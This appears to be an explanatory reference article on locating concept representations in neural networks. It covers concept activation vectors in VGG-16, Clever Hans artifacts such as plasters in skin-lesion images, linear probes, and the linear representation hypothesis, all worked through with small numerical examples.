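# Locating concept representations in neural networks: input space and learned internal layers

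## Concepts, activations and directions

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "zebra", "fire engine" or "melanoma". Many image classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. The constants in that arithmetic, called weights, are learned from labelled pictures rather than set by a programmer. People describe pictures in other terms, such as stripes, rulers, redness or shirt collars. A concept is a property like these that a person can name and recognise in examples. Researchers who study concept representations try to find where in the chain of arithmetic a concept shows up, and in what form. The usual candidate is a direction in the space of numbers that one layer of the network computes.

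In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, for example, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) trained a skin-lesion classifier. They started with VGG-16, a standard network already trained on everyday photographs, and trained it further on ISIC 2019, a public collection of close-up photographs of skin lesions. It classified 82.15% of the held-back images correctly. The largest class is "melanocytic nevus", the ordinary benign mole, and it is the only class in which some photographs show a brightly coloured plaster next to the lesion. In *Interpretations are Useful*, Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) found such plasters in about half of the benign images in the ISIC data they used, and in none of the malignant ones.

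The training labels don't mark the plaster as irrelevant. If a plaster raises the score for "melanocytic nevus", the network may classify a melanoma photographed beside one as harmless. That could delay treatment, and according to *The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images* (2018), simple surgery can cure a melanoma at an early stage. So it would be useful to know where the network represents "plaster". In an ordinary program, one could search for a variable with that name, but VGG-16 has only weights and the numbers it computes with them.

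### From pixels to activations

A photograph enters VGG-16 as a grid of 224 × 224 pixels, each with one number for red, one for green and one for blue, which makes 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. Written as a list, these numbers are a point in a space with 150,528 axes, called the input space, just as the pair (3, 5) is a point on a sheet of graph paper. The rules for adding, measuring and comparing such lists are the same as for pairs, so examples with two numbers are enough to explain nearly everything that follows.

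The network then transforms the list in steps called layers. In *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) built VGG-16 by repeating three simple operations. The main one is the filter. A filter in the first layer has 27 weights, one for each number in a 3 × 3 patch of pixels, plus a constant. The network multiplies each number in the patch by its weight, adds up the products and the constant, and puts the result at the matching place in an output grid. It does this at every position in the image with the same weights, so identical blue edges in two corners of the image produce the same number at two places in the grid. The first layer has 64 filters, so it produces 64 output grids, called channels.

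A threshold called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, follows each filter. It replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the others unchanged. Without a threshold or another nonlinear step between them, a chain of filters would be equivalent to a single weighted sum, however many layers it had. The remaining operation, max-pooling, keeps the largest number in each 2 × 2 block of a grid and drops the other three. This halves the grid's height and width and discards some information about exact position.

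Stacking the layers widens the region of the photograph that each number depends on. Two 3 × 3 filters in a row cover 5 × 5 pixels, three cover 7 × 7, and each pooling step makes the region grow faster. VGG-16 has 13 filter layers with five pooling steps among them, followed by three fully connected layers. Each output of a fully connected layer is a weighted sum of all the numbers in the previous layer.

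| Point in VGG-16 | Grid × channels | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 224 × 224 × 3 | 150,528 |
| After the first filter layer | 224 × 224 × 64 | 3,211,264 |
| After the first pooling | 112 × 112 × 64 | 802,816 |
| After the second pooling | 56 × 56 × 128 | 401,408 |
| After the third pooling | 28 × 28 × 256 | 200,704 |
| After the fourth pooling | 14 × 14 × 512 | 100,352 |
| After the fifth pooling | 7 × 7 × 512 | 25,088 |
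| First two fully connected layers | none | 4,096 each |

The last layer outputs one number per class, called the class score. The softmax then turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one.

Each number a layer outputs is the activation of one unit. The list of a layer's activations for one photograph is an activation vector, a point in that layer's activation space. Every photograph thus has a position in input space and another in the activation space of each layer.

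A network can be cut in two at a chosen layer. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, write *f* for the part from the input up to that layer (the feature extractor) and *h* for the part from that layer to the score of one class (the head). The class score for a photograph *x* is then *h*(*f*(*x*)). If the cut comes after the fifth pooling, the feature extractor turns 150,528 numbers into 25,088, and the head turns those into a score. If the cut is at "layer 0", the feature extractor returns its input unchanged and the head is the whole network. Cutting doesn't change the score, but it lets an investigator record the numbers at the cut for many photographs, or change them by hand and run only the head to see what happens to the score.

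### Directions in a layer with two units

Suppose a layer has two units. A photograph of a mole gives the activation vector (1, 2), and the same mole with a plaster beside it gives (4, 6), so the plaster moves the activations by (3, 4). This vector has length √(3² + 4²) = 5. Dividing it by its length gives (0.6, 0.8), a vector of length one that shows only the direction of the change. If plasters move the activations of other photographs in the same direction, (0.6, 0.8) is the concept direction for "plaster" in this layer. A concept activation vector (CAV) is an estimate of such a direction from the activations of examples with and without the concept.

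A direction can also be used to measure how far along it an activation vector lies. If the direction has length one, this position is the dot product of the vector and the direction, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For the bare mole, it is 1 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.2. For the mole with the plaster, it is 4 × 0.6 + 6 × 0.8 = 7.2. The two positions differ by 5, which is the length of the move.

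The midpoint between the two readings is 4.7, and all the points with that reading form a straight line on the graph paper. This line separates the points classified as "plaster" from those classified as "no plaster". With three units the boundary would be a plane, and with more units it is called a hyperplane. The direction perpendicular to the boundary is called its normal, which here is (0.6, 0.8). Moving along the boundary, for example by (4, −3), doesn't change the reading, since 4 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.8 = 0.

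Many boundaries can separate the same points, though. The vertical line where the first activation equals 2.5 also puts the two moles on opposite sides, but its normal, (1, 0), is not the direction in which the plaster moved the activations. The normal to a good boundary is therefore not the same thing as a concept direction, even when the two are close.

The last tool is the gradient of the head, which lists how fast the class score changes as each activation changes. Suppose the head multiplies the two activations together. At (1, 2) the score is 2 and the gradient is (2, 1), so a small increase in the first activation raises the score by twice that increase, and a small increase in the second raises it by an equal amount. The dot product of the gradient with a direction gives the rate of change along that direction, which Kim and colleagues call the conceptual sensitivity when the direction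 is a CAV. For the direction (0.6, 0.8) towards "plaster", the rate is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, so a step of 0.1 adds about 0.2 to the score. The gradient is accurate only near the point where it is computed. A rate of 2 over the full distance of 5 would predict a rise of 10, but the score at (4, 6) is 24, a rise of 22.

### Concepts, artifacts and a horse

Kim and colleagues define a concept by a set of example images. The set can be small (30 pictures from a search engine in some of their experiments), and the concept need not be one of the classes the network was trained to distinguish. This makes the method flexible, but whoever collects the pictures decides what the concept includes. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), for example, lists "plaster", "band-aid", "colorful patch" and "blue coloured band-aid or patch" as separate irrelevant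 concepts for skin-lesion models, though one set of example images could cover all four.

An artifact is a concept that accompanies a class in the training data but should not count as evidence for it. Whether a concept is an artifact depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives the example of a classifier for land birds and waterbirds. Water in the background is an artifact if the aim is to recognise the bird by its body, but it is relevant evidence if the aim is to sort birds by habitat. Experts mostly agree on which concepts are artifacts in images of skin lesions. *Artifact-Based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models* (2022) uses seven kinds: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink markings and patches on the skin. Some artifacts may have no name. In the experiments in *Unmasking Biases and Reliability Concerns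 in Convolutional Neural Networks Analysis* (2026), networks could still tell malignant images from benign ones from 20 × 20-pixel crops that mostly show black or skin-toned background, though performance dropped markedly on ISIC 2019.

A classifier that gives right answers by relying on an artifact shows Clever Hans behaviour. Hans was a horse in Berlin who, in the early 1900s, appeared to read, count and do sums, tapping out the answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested him and reported the results in *Clever Hans*, first published in German in 1907. Hans tapped the number on a card correctly in 98% of 42 tests when the questioner knew it, but in only 8% of 49 tests when nobody present could see the card. When Pfungst fitted him with large blinders, Hans answered 89% of questions correctly if he could see the questioner and 6% if he could not. The questioners were unknowingly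 jerking their heads slightly upward when the taps reached the right number, and Hans was responding to that movement.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, describe a close parallel in machine learning. They compared a neural network with an older type of image classifier on a standard collection of photographs, and both recognised horses very well. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried a small line of text naming their source. When the researchers cut out this text, the older classifier's evidence for "horse" weakened sharply, while the neural network's hardly changed. When they pasted the text onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

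Test accuracy had not revealed any of this, and in general it can't when the test images come from the same source as the training images and carry the same artifacts. Anders and colleagues show why with points on a graph. Two classes differ only in height, so a simple classifier trained on them learns a horizontal boundary. The researchers then shift some points of one class to the right, to represent an artifact, and retrain the classifier. The new boundary is tilted. It still separates the classes perfectly, but its normal now has a horizontal component, so the artifact affects the score. The skin-lesion classifier's 82.15% accuracy comes from images that Anders and colleagues split off from the same collection as the training images, so that figure alone doesn't show how much of the result depends on plasters.

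### Reading, use and control

"Does the network represent plasters?" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them is often mistaken for evidence for another.

In one sense, a layer represents a concept if one can detect the concept from the layer's activations alone, for example by telling whether a photograph shows a plaster. A common test is a linear probe, a classifier that looks for a separating hyperplane in the layer's activation space. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in a simple form. The test is easy to pass, however, because a layer with thousands of units allows many possible hyperplanes. Kim and colleagues point out that even a random set of images yields a concept activation vector (CAV).

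The question can also be whether the class score depends on the plaster. If the head on the two-unit layer computes four times the first activation minus three times the second, the bare mole at (1, 2) and the mole with the plaster at (4, 6) both score −2. The plaster is perfectly readable in the layer but has no effect on the score. Similarly, the numerals on Hans's cards were in plain view, but Pfungst observed that the horse never looked at the words he was supposed to read or the objects he was supposed to count. Pfungst had to block the horse's view of the questioner to find out what the answers depended on.

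Control, which means adding or removing the plaster in the activations without changing anything else, is harder still. Suppose that hair in the photograph moves the activations of the two-unit layer along (1, 0). A hairy mole without a plaster might then have activations (6, 2). Its reading along the plaster direction is 5.2, which is above the boundary at 4.7, so the probe wrongly detects a plaster. Resetting the reading to 2.2, the value for the bare mole, moves the activations to (4.2, −0.4). This correction removes part of the hair and no plaster, and it produces a negative activation, which a layer ending in a ReLU cannot output.

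The problem arises because the two directions are not at right angles. If hair had moved the activations at right angles to the plaster direction, along (0.8, −0.6), the plaster reading would have stayed at 2.2 and needed no correction. Anders and colleagues distinguish between testing whether a model is sensitive to an artifact and making it insensitive. One of their methods for making a model insensitive resets activations in this way. They call it a strong assumption that all other concepts lie at right angles to the one they remove.

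## Why a concept is hard to express as one direction in pixels

In the two-unit layer, a plaster moved the activations by (3, 4), and the arithmetic assumed that it would move the activations for other photographs in the same direction. There is little reason to expect a shared direction in raw pixels, because a plaster can lie to the left or right of the mole, can have one of several colours, and hides whatever is under it. A toy image with 100 pixels is enough to calculate the effect of changing only the plaster's position.

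### A spot in a strip of 100 pixels

For example, a camera might record strips, each a single row of 100 grey pixels. In an empty strip, every pixel is zero plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. In other strips, a spot adds 1 to one pixel. The concept is "has a spot". A linear reading is the strip's dot product with a direction whose entries are the pixel weights.

Medical imaging researchers face the same problem when looking for a tumour in a noisy scan, and they have a formula for the best linear reading. Zhou, Li and Anastasio (2019), in *Approximating the Ideal Observer and Hotelling Observer for binary signal detection tasks*, score a reading by how far the signal shifts its average, divided by its typical spread. The weights that maximize this ratio are w = K⁻¹Δ, where Δ is the average image with the signal minus the average image without it, and K is the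 covariance matrix, which records how much each pixel varies and how the pixels vary together. The square of the maximum ratio is the dot product of Δ and w.

Suppose the spot is always at pixel 40. Then Δ is 1 at that pixel and 0 everywhere else. Each pixel has a variance of 0.1² = 0.01, so the formula gives pixel 40 a weight of 1/0.01 = 100 and every other pixel a weight of 0. The squared ratio is 100, so the spot shifts the reading by 10 standard deviations. A boundary halfway between the two averages misclassifies about three strips in ten million.

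If the spot is instead equally likely to land on any of the 100 pixels, it raises each pixel by only 0.01 on average. The best weights are then all equal, so the reading is the sum of the strip. A spot raises this sum by 1. The noise in the sum has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √100 = 1, because the standard deviation of a sum of independent noise terms grows with the square root of their number. The shift has fallen from 10 standard deviations to 1, and a halfway boundary now misclassifies 31% of strips.

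If the spot is also bright or dark at random, adding 1 or −1, the average strip with a spot is zero everywhere, like the average empty strip. Δ is then zero, and the formula gives no direction. For any choice of weights, a strip with a spot is equally likely to give a higher or lower reading than an empty strip. The spots still widen the spread of the sum, so a boundary well off centre can do slightly better than chance. With equal numbers of both kinds of strip, a boundary at a sum of 1 misclassifies about 45% of them instead of 50%.

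The spot is ten times as large as the noise in all these cases, so anyone looking at a plot of the strip would see it at once. They would look for a pixel that stands out, wherever it is. *Approximating the Ideal Observer for joint signal detection and localization tasks* (2020) describes a detector of this kind, which applies one template for each possible location and keeps the largest result. A single direction in pixel space can only give a weighted sum of the pixels, so it cannot reproduce this maximum. Zhou and colleagues note that the best possible detector is generally a non-linear function of the image.

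The figures 10, 1 and 0 don't transfer directly to plasters. A plaster covers many pixels, so it changes a sum over the pixels much more than one spot does. But skin tone and lighting also shift large areas of a photograph together, unlike independent noise, and those shifts add up in the sum too.

### Two filters, a threshold and a sum

A convolutional layer can find a pixel in the strip that sticks out by using two filters, each one pixel wide. The first filter multiplies each pixel by 1 and the second by −1. Both then subtract 0.5 and apply a ReLU. A noisy pixel at 0.1 gives zero in both channels, while a bright spot gives about 0.5 in the first channel and a dark spot gives about 0.5 in the second.

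The next step is to sum each channel over the 100 positions. A strip with a bright spot becomes roughly (0.5, 0), and one with a dark spot becomes roughly (0, 0.5). An empty strip almost always becomes (0, 0), because noise must reach five standard deviations to pass the threshold, which happens in about one empty strip in 17,000. Reading along the direction (1, 1) adds the two numbers, giving 0 for an empty strip and about 0.5 for a spot of either sign. A boundary at 0.05 misclassifies about four strips in a million, even though no direction in pixel space was useful for this task.

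The improvement depends on the threshold. Without it, both totals would be linear readings of the pixels, and neither could beat the best one.

Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024), in *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks*, study a more general version of the strip. Their images consist of *k* patches of *d* numbers each. One patch, chosen at random, contains a fixed pattern with a plus or minus sign, and every patch has Gaussian noise. The network has to identify the sign, so their units subtract the second thresholded filter from the first, whereas detecting a spot requires adding them. They prove that a fully connected network trained by a method such as gradient descent needs a number of images that grows at least as fast as *k*²*d*, while a number that grows roughly as *k* + *d* is enough for a convolutional network. If *k* and *d* are both 100, these expressions equal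 1,000,000 and 200, though the theorems leave constant factors open. The fully connected network has to discover where the patches are and then learn the pattern separately in each one, while a convolutional network uses the same weights in every patch. Both networks can learn from pixels to find a pattern whose position varies, but sharing filters greatly reduces the number of images needed.

Summing over positions brings the directions in which different spots move the activations closer together. Before the sum, the layer has 200 activations, one per channel and position. A bright spot at pixel 40 changes one of them and a bright spot at pixel 41 changes another, so the two spots move the activation vector at right angles to each other. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. The cosine between the movement caused by one spot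 and the average movement over all spots is only 0.07 before the sum, 0.71 after it, and 1 once the two channels are also added together. Yet a probe with equal weights on all 200 activations could already detect the spot before the sum, because it would compute the same total as summing over positions and then channels. A concept can thus be easy to detect in a layer's activations before there is one direction along which it moves every image.

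VGG-16's convolutional layers are pooled over 2 × 2 blocks rather than summed over the whole image, which leaves a grid of positions. Kim and colleagues flatten such a grid into one long vector before they compute a CAV. A concept's position in the image can therefore still matter deep in the network. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) lists this dependence on position as one of three properties that users of CAVs should check.

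### Why a watermark is not a constant shift

A watermark that always covers the same pixels avoids the problem of place, and it might seem that adding it means adding a fixed vector. Anders and colleagues do treat artifacts this way in their toy example with two classes of points. For images they switch to blending, the operation by which photo editors lay one picture over another:

new pixel = (1 − α) × old pixel + α × watermark pixel

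Adding the watermark changes each pixel by α × (watermark pixel − old pixel), where α is the opacity, from 0 (invisible) to 1 (opaque). This change depends on the old pixel, so it differs from image to image.

An opaque grey watermark with brightness 0.5, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), changes a pixel of light skin at 0.7 by −0.2 and a pixel of a dark mole at 0.2 by +0.3. If both backgrounds are equally common, the average change is +0.05. Adding that constant to the two pixels would give 0.75 and 0.25, but the real watermark makes both 0.5. Subtraction can't remove an opaque watermark either, because the information under it is gone.

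Even brightening a whole image can have this effect. In *From Hope to Safety*, Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023) brightened X-rays of children's hands by blending them 30% towards white. On the usual 0–255 scale, this raises a black pixel by 76.5 and a pixel at 200 by 16.5, and leaves a white pixel unchanged. They also inserted timestamps into everyday photographs and measured how the activations in the last convolutional layer changed. A black timestamp on a dark background hardly changed them. A CAV generally agreed less well with the change in individual images than with the average change.

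A linear probe can easily detect an opaque watermark in a fixed place, because the watermark sets the same pixels to the same values every time. The probe can compare the pixels of light letters with the dark gaps between them. But adding the watermark does not shift every image by the same vector, because the change in each pixel depends on its original value.

### Separating a few hundred photographs

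An investigator might test whether one direction in pixel space represents plasters by training a linear probe on raw photographs. Suppose 150 photographs have a plaster and 150 don't, and the probe finds a hyperplane that separates them perfectly. This doesn't show that such a direction exists, because the probe would also have found a separating hyperplane if the labels had been assigned by coin flips.

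The probe has to meet 300 conditions, one per photograph, and it has 150,528 weights to adjust. Unless one photograph is an exact weighted sum of the others, some choice of weights gives a reading of exactly +1 for every photograph with one label and −1 for every photograph with the other, no matter which photographs have which label.

The same effect appears on a small scale with points on a plane. If three points don't lie on one line, a line can separate them under all eight ways of assigning two labels. If there are four points and no three lie on a line, this works for 14 of the 16 labellings. Thomas Cover's 1965 theorem extends this count to any number of points and dimensions. According to the textbook *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019), the theorem implies that the expected largest number of randomly labelled points that a hyperplane can separate is twice the number of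 dimensions. For photographs in input space, that number is about 300,000.

Cover's formula gives an exact probability only under certain assumptions, such as a symmetric distribution of the points, and photographs may not satisfy them. *On the probability of linear separability through intrinsic volumes* (2024) cites a conjecture by Bruckstein and Cover that the probability is never lower than the formula gives. For a few hundred photographs, counting the weights and conditions is enough.

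The investigator needs to test the probe on photographs that were not used in training. If the labels were assigned by coin flip, the probe would get about half of these right, however well it did on the training set. Sorting 40 of 50 correctly would be meaningful, because guessing would do that well only about once in 84,000 attempts. The new photographs must not be near-copies of the training ones. In ImageNet, a public collection of everyday photographs, Anders and colleagues found a large group of almost identical pictures in the class "laptop". A probe trained on some of these would probably classify the others correctly without having found anything general.

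A few hundred photographs are also nearly always separable inside the network, because every convolutional layer of VGG-16 has more than 100,000 activations. Only accuracy on new photographs can show that one layer gives a better reading of the concept than another.

### Adding the CAV at layers 0, 4 and 10

While a probe tests whether a concept can be read, Anders and colleagues tested what happens when a CAV is added at three depths of VGG-16, including the input. They added a vector because a plaster or a shirt collar often has no single form in pixels to insert into every test image.

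They first collected photographs from the class in which the artifact occurs, some with the artifact and some without. At the chosen layer, they trained a linear support vector machine, which looks for a hyperplane that separates the two sets of activations by a wide margin. They used the normal to this hyperplane as the concept activation vector (CAV). They then mixed the CAV in equal parts with the activations of each test image and ran the remaining layers on the result. If the CAV represents something that the network uses as evidence for the artifact's class, the average probability of that class should rise.

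For the plasters in ISIC 2019, the class is "melanocytic nevus", the benign mole:

| CAV added at | Mean probability of "melanocytic nevus" | Mean probability of the true class |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| Layer 0 (pixels) | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| Layer 4 | 0.94 | 0.30 |
| Layer 10 | 0.94 | 0.11 |

The true class varies by photograph and is often "melanocytic nevus" itself, so the two columns can add up to more than one. Anders and colleagues used the whole training set here because the official test set has no public labels. The true class therefore starts at 0.97, although the classifier got only 82.15% of the held-out images right.

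The plaster CAV has the expected effect at layers 4 and 10 but the opposite effect at the input (layer 0). The researchers saw the same contrast in Adience, a collection of face photographs in which shirt collars are common among men and rare among women. They trained another VGG-16 to classify the faces as "male" or "female", with 94.02% accuracy, and computed a collar CAV from hand-picked photographs of men with and without collars. Adding this CAV at layer 10 raised the mean probability of "male" from 0.51 to 0.94, while adding it at layer 0 lowered the probability to 0.32.

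The Adience test on faces rules out the explanation that the network labeled images as moles only because that was the most common class. "Melanocytic nevus" is the largest class in ISIC 2019, and a network with badly distorted activations might default to it. In the Adience test, the two classes started almost equal, at 0.51 and 0.49, so there was no dominant class to default to.

A rise in the right class doesn't prove that the CAV represents the artifact alone. Anders and colleagues conclude only that it represents some feature specific to the class, and they suspect that their collar CAV also includes uncovered ears. The effect also seems too large. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) cut plasters out of ISIC photographs and pasted them onto test images for two other networks. One network's accuracy fell from 84% to 79% and the other's from 87% to 82%. The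 networks and measures differ, but the CAV's reduction of the true class from 0.97 to 0.11 suggests that it moved the activations much further than a real plaster would.

### Concepts that pixels express well

Some concepts are easier to find in the pixels than in later layers. One example is colour in Colored MNIST, a version of the MNIST handwritten digits, which are normally white on black. Anders and colleagues coloured 20% of the images of a digit, using a different colour for each digit, and trained a small network with two convolutional layers. They computed a CAV for each colour at the input and after the first convolutional layer, and traced its readings back to the red, green and blue channels. For a blue artifact, the reading depended mostly on red and green, as expected, because turning a white stroke blue means removing red and green. The CAV represented the colour more precisely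 at the input than after the first convolutional layer.

The strip helps to explain this. In an uncoloured digit, every pixel is black, white or grey, so its red, green and blue values are equal. If we subtract each pixel's red value from its blue value and add up the differences over the whole image, the result is exactly zero, whatever the digit's shape or position. For a blue digit, the result is clearly positive. As with the wandering spot, the best approach is to give every position the same weights, but here the background adds no noise to the sum. In a photograph of skin, the sum is not fixed at zero, because skin has a colour of its own that varies with the person and the light.

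Fixed borders and watermarks are also exceptions. In ImageNet photographs, Anders and colleagues found that a grey border with a watermark around mountain bikes, and a laptop lid always shown from the same angle, stood out most clearly at the input layer. They measured this on maps of which pixels or activations influenced the class score, so the evidence about the pixels themselves is indirect. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) likewise advises that the best layer depends on the concept and the network, and that shallower layers may represent some concepts better.

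### What goes wrong at layer 0

Anders and colleagues attribute the failure at layer 0 to the raw pixels, which they think are too complex for a CAV to describe before the network has built more stable representations. The strip supports part of this explanation. Its figures of 10, 1 and 0 come from the exact averages and covariances, so a better estimator or more examples could not improve them. Any linear reading of the pixels weakens in the same way if plasters appear in many places and colours.

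But this mainly limits reading a concept from an image, whereas the test involved adding one. Pixel space does contain directions that add a plaster. For example, adding a vector that represents a blue rectangle in the top left corner would produce something close to a plaster in most photographs, and might well raise the network's score for "melanocytic nevus". However, no single direction represents plasters wherever they appear, and there is no reason to expect a method that learns from examples with plasters in many places to return the corner rectangle.

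The choice of estimator may have made the problem worse. The weights of a linear SVM are a weighted sum of its training examples, positive for one set and negative for the other. At layer 0 those examples are photographs, so the CAV is itself a picture, a weighted overlay of many moles and plasters. Even when the boundary separates the two sets well, its normal can differ from the concept direction, as it did in the two-unit layer. Pahde and colleagues compared SVM directions with the difference between the two sets' averages in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16, and the difference of averages was closer to the true direction in every one. The SVM has this weakness throughout the network, so this alone can't explain why adding the CAV works at layer 10 and fails at layer 0. The weakness could be more severe in the pixels, but their comparison doesn't test this because it begins after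 the first convolutional layer. The difference of averages isn't a complete remedy either, because it also includes any other differences between photographs with and without plasters, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* warns.

The figures from Anders and colleagues suggest that the overlay at layer 0 acted largely as evidence against "melanocytic nevus". About half of the photographs show benign moles, and for these the probability of the true class must have dropped to almost zero. The overall average of 0.38 must then come from the other half, where the true class still averages nearly 0.8. Anders and colleagues describe the effect as generally confusing, and the network may have been unable to cope with a half-and-half mix of photograph and overlay, which resembles nothing in the training set, but it continued to recognise most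 of the other lesions.

When Anders and colleagues reset only the pixels' component along the CAV, the true class's score recovered from 0.38 to 0.83. Most of the damage therefore came from the movement along the CAV, and little from the fading of the photograph. When they added the CAV for the laptop lid at layer 0, the scores of both the true class and "laptop" fell, although the balance shifted towards "laptop". The lid always occupies the same pixels, so a change in its position can't explain the fall.

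The evidence shows that these CAVs fail at the input, and the strip gives a good reason to expect trouble for any concept whose position in the image varies. We don't yet know how much of the failure on moles and faces is due to pixel space itself. One test would be to add three vectors to the same photographs at layer 0, in increasing amounts: the SVM's CAV, the difference of averages, and a random vector of equal length. If the random vector lowered the probability of "melanocytic nevus" as much as the CAV did, unnatural inputs would be the likely cause. If the difference of averages raised that probability, the SVM would be the cause.

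## What it means for a network to represent a concept as a direction

The plaster CAV raised the probability of "melanocytic nevus" at layers 4 and 10 of VGG-16 but lowered it in pixel space. A common explanation is that trained networks represent concepts as directions in their inner layers. Researchers call this the linear representation hypothesis, but they use the name for several different claims, and one can be true of a layer while another is false.

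### Four pictures and three claims

Suppose four pictures show a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square, and the concept is "square". The table gives the activations of two possible layers with two units each. The layers differ only in the last row.

| Picture | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Red square | (5, 0) | (5, 0) |
| Blue circle | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
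| Blue square | (0, 5) | (4, 1) |

One claim is that a linear classifier can read the concept. This requires weights *w* and a constant *b* such that, for every picture *x*,

*w* · *f*(*x*) + *b* > 0 if *x* has the concept, and *w* · *f*(*x*) + *b* < 0 if it doesn't.

Both layers pass. In each, the two activations add up to 1 for circles and 5 for squares, so *w* = (1, 1) and *b* = −3 separate circles from squares.

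Another claim concerns what happens when only the concept changes. If *x*′ has the concept and *x* is the same picture without it, then

*f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*) = α*v*,

where the vector *v* is the same for all such pairs and α is a positive number that may vary from pair to pair. Layer B passes, because turning a circle into a square adds (4, 0) for both colours. Layer A fails. There the change adds (4, 0) to a red picture and (0, 4) to a blue one, and these vectors are at right angles.

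The failure matters to anyone who wants to change the concept. In layer A, red pictures have a larger first activation and blue pictures a larger second one. Adding the red pictures' vector (4, 0) to the blue circle gives (4, 1), which has the readings of a red square, so the colour changes along with the intended change in shape.

The third claim is that several concepts add up:

*f*(*x*) = *b* + *z*₁*a*₁ + *z*₂*a*₂ + …,

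where *z*₁, *z*₂ and so on give the strength of each concept in the picture and *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on are fixed vectors. In layer B, the red circle supplies the starting point (1, 0), "square" adds (4, 0) and "blue" adds (−1, 1). The blue square is then at (4, 1), as in the table. If it were at (8, 1) instead, "square" would still have a single direction, but the shift would be twice as long for blue pictures and the sum would no longer come out right. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, call the three properties linear separability, directional linearity and additive linearity.

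A plain sum of concept vectors doesn't record which concepts belong together. A picture of a red square beside a blue circle contains the same four concepts as a picture of a blue square beside a red circle, so the sum gives both the same activations. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, make the same objection using digit sequences, since a sum of vectors for 2, 1 and 7 can't distinguish 2, 1, 7 from 2, 7, 1. Their alternative gives each digit a vector and each position another, multiplies every entry of the digit's vector by every entry of its position's vector, and adds up the resulting grids. When they replaced the internal state of small sequence-copying and sequence-reversing networks with an approximation of this kind, the networks still produced the right output 99.97% of the time. A linear classifier can still read the digit at a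 given position from such a sum, so the alternative changes what counts as a concept more than it abandons linearity.

### Versions of the hypothesis

Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted five papers using the phrase by the end of 2022 and 612 by December 2025. They trace the growth to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). In that paper's version of the hypothesis, which is close to the third claim, activations are a sum of features, each with its own direction. A feature is roughly what this reference calls a concept, though people may have no name for it. Elhage and colleagues add that features are almost certainly non-linear functions of the input, and that only the step from features to activations is linear. In the strip of pixels, for example, a threshold had to detect the spot before a sum could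 represent it.

Smith's 2024 essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* distinguishes a strong and a weak form of the claim that networks represent features as directions. The strong form, as Lee and colleagues state it, is that a network represents all the features it uses this way, so one exception would refute it. The weak form is that a network represents some of its features this way, which almost nothing could refute.

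Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish three other forms of linear representation in language models, which predict the next word of a text. In the subspace form, the vectors for "king" and "queen" differ in the same direction as those for "man" and "woman". In the measurement form, a linear probe can read the concept. In the intervention form, adding a vector changes the concept without changing others.

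They prove that these forms are connected, and the first connection takes one line. A language model ends with a vector λ for the text so far and a vector γ for each possible next word, and the softmax makes a word's probability proportional to exp(λ · γ). If the next word is either "king" or "queen", the logarithm of the odds of "queen" is therefore

λ · γ(queen) − λ · γ(king) = λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king)).

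If all such word pairs differ along one direction, that direction also serves as the weights of a linear probe. For the intervention form, Park and colleagues need a different vector, whose dot product is positive with the direction for male and female words and zero with the direction of any concept that can vary independently, such as English versus French. Adding this vector to λ makes "queen" more likely relative to "king" without affecting the odds between "king" and the French "roi".

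The proof depends on the softmax coming directly after λ, so it covers only the last layer. The same limit applies to an image classifier. In VGG-16, the log-odds of "melanoma" against "melanocytic nevus" are a weighted sum of the last 4,096 activations by construction. This doesn't show whether layer 10 represents that contrast as a direction, or whether the network represents plasters as one, since plasters have no class score. Lee and colleagues note that experiments on language models usually find the clearest linear structure in intermediate layers, where the proofs don't apply, and they list this mismatch as an open problem.

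In any layer, a concept's reading vector can differ from its moving vector because the reading vector must be at right angles to the directions of the other concepts to avoid picking them up. In the earlier two-unit layer, hair moved the activations along (1, 0) and so raised the plaster reading along (0.6, 0.8). The weights (0, 1.25) avoid this by giving 1 for a step along the plaster direction and 0 for any amount of hair, although they point in neither direction. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, use a similar example to show that two concepts can have directions only 60° apart and still be perfectly readable.

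Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, go further and argue that the two kinds of vector belong to different spaces, even though a computer stores both as lists of numbers. For example, suppose someone doubles the weights and constant of one filter in VGG-16 and halves the weights that the next layer applies to its output. ReLU and max-pooling preserve the factor of two, so every class score stays the same. In the two-unit layer, doubling the first activation changes the plaster's shift from (3, 4) to (6, 4), but the reading vector has to change from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.3, 0.8) to give the same readings. The two vectors were parallel before the change, and the cosine of the angle between them is now 0.81.

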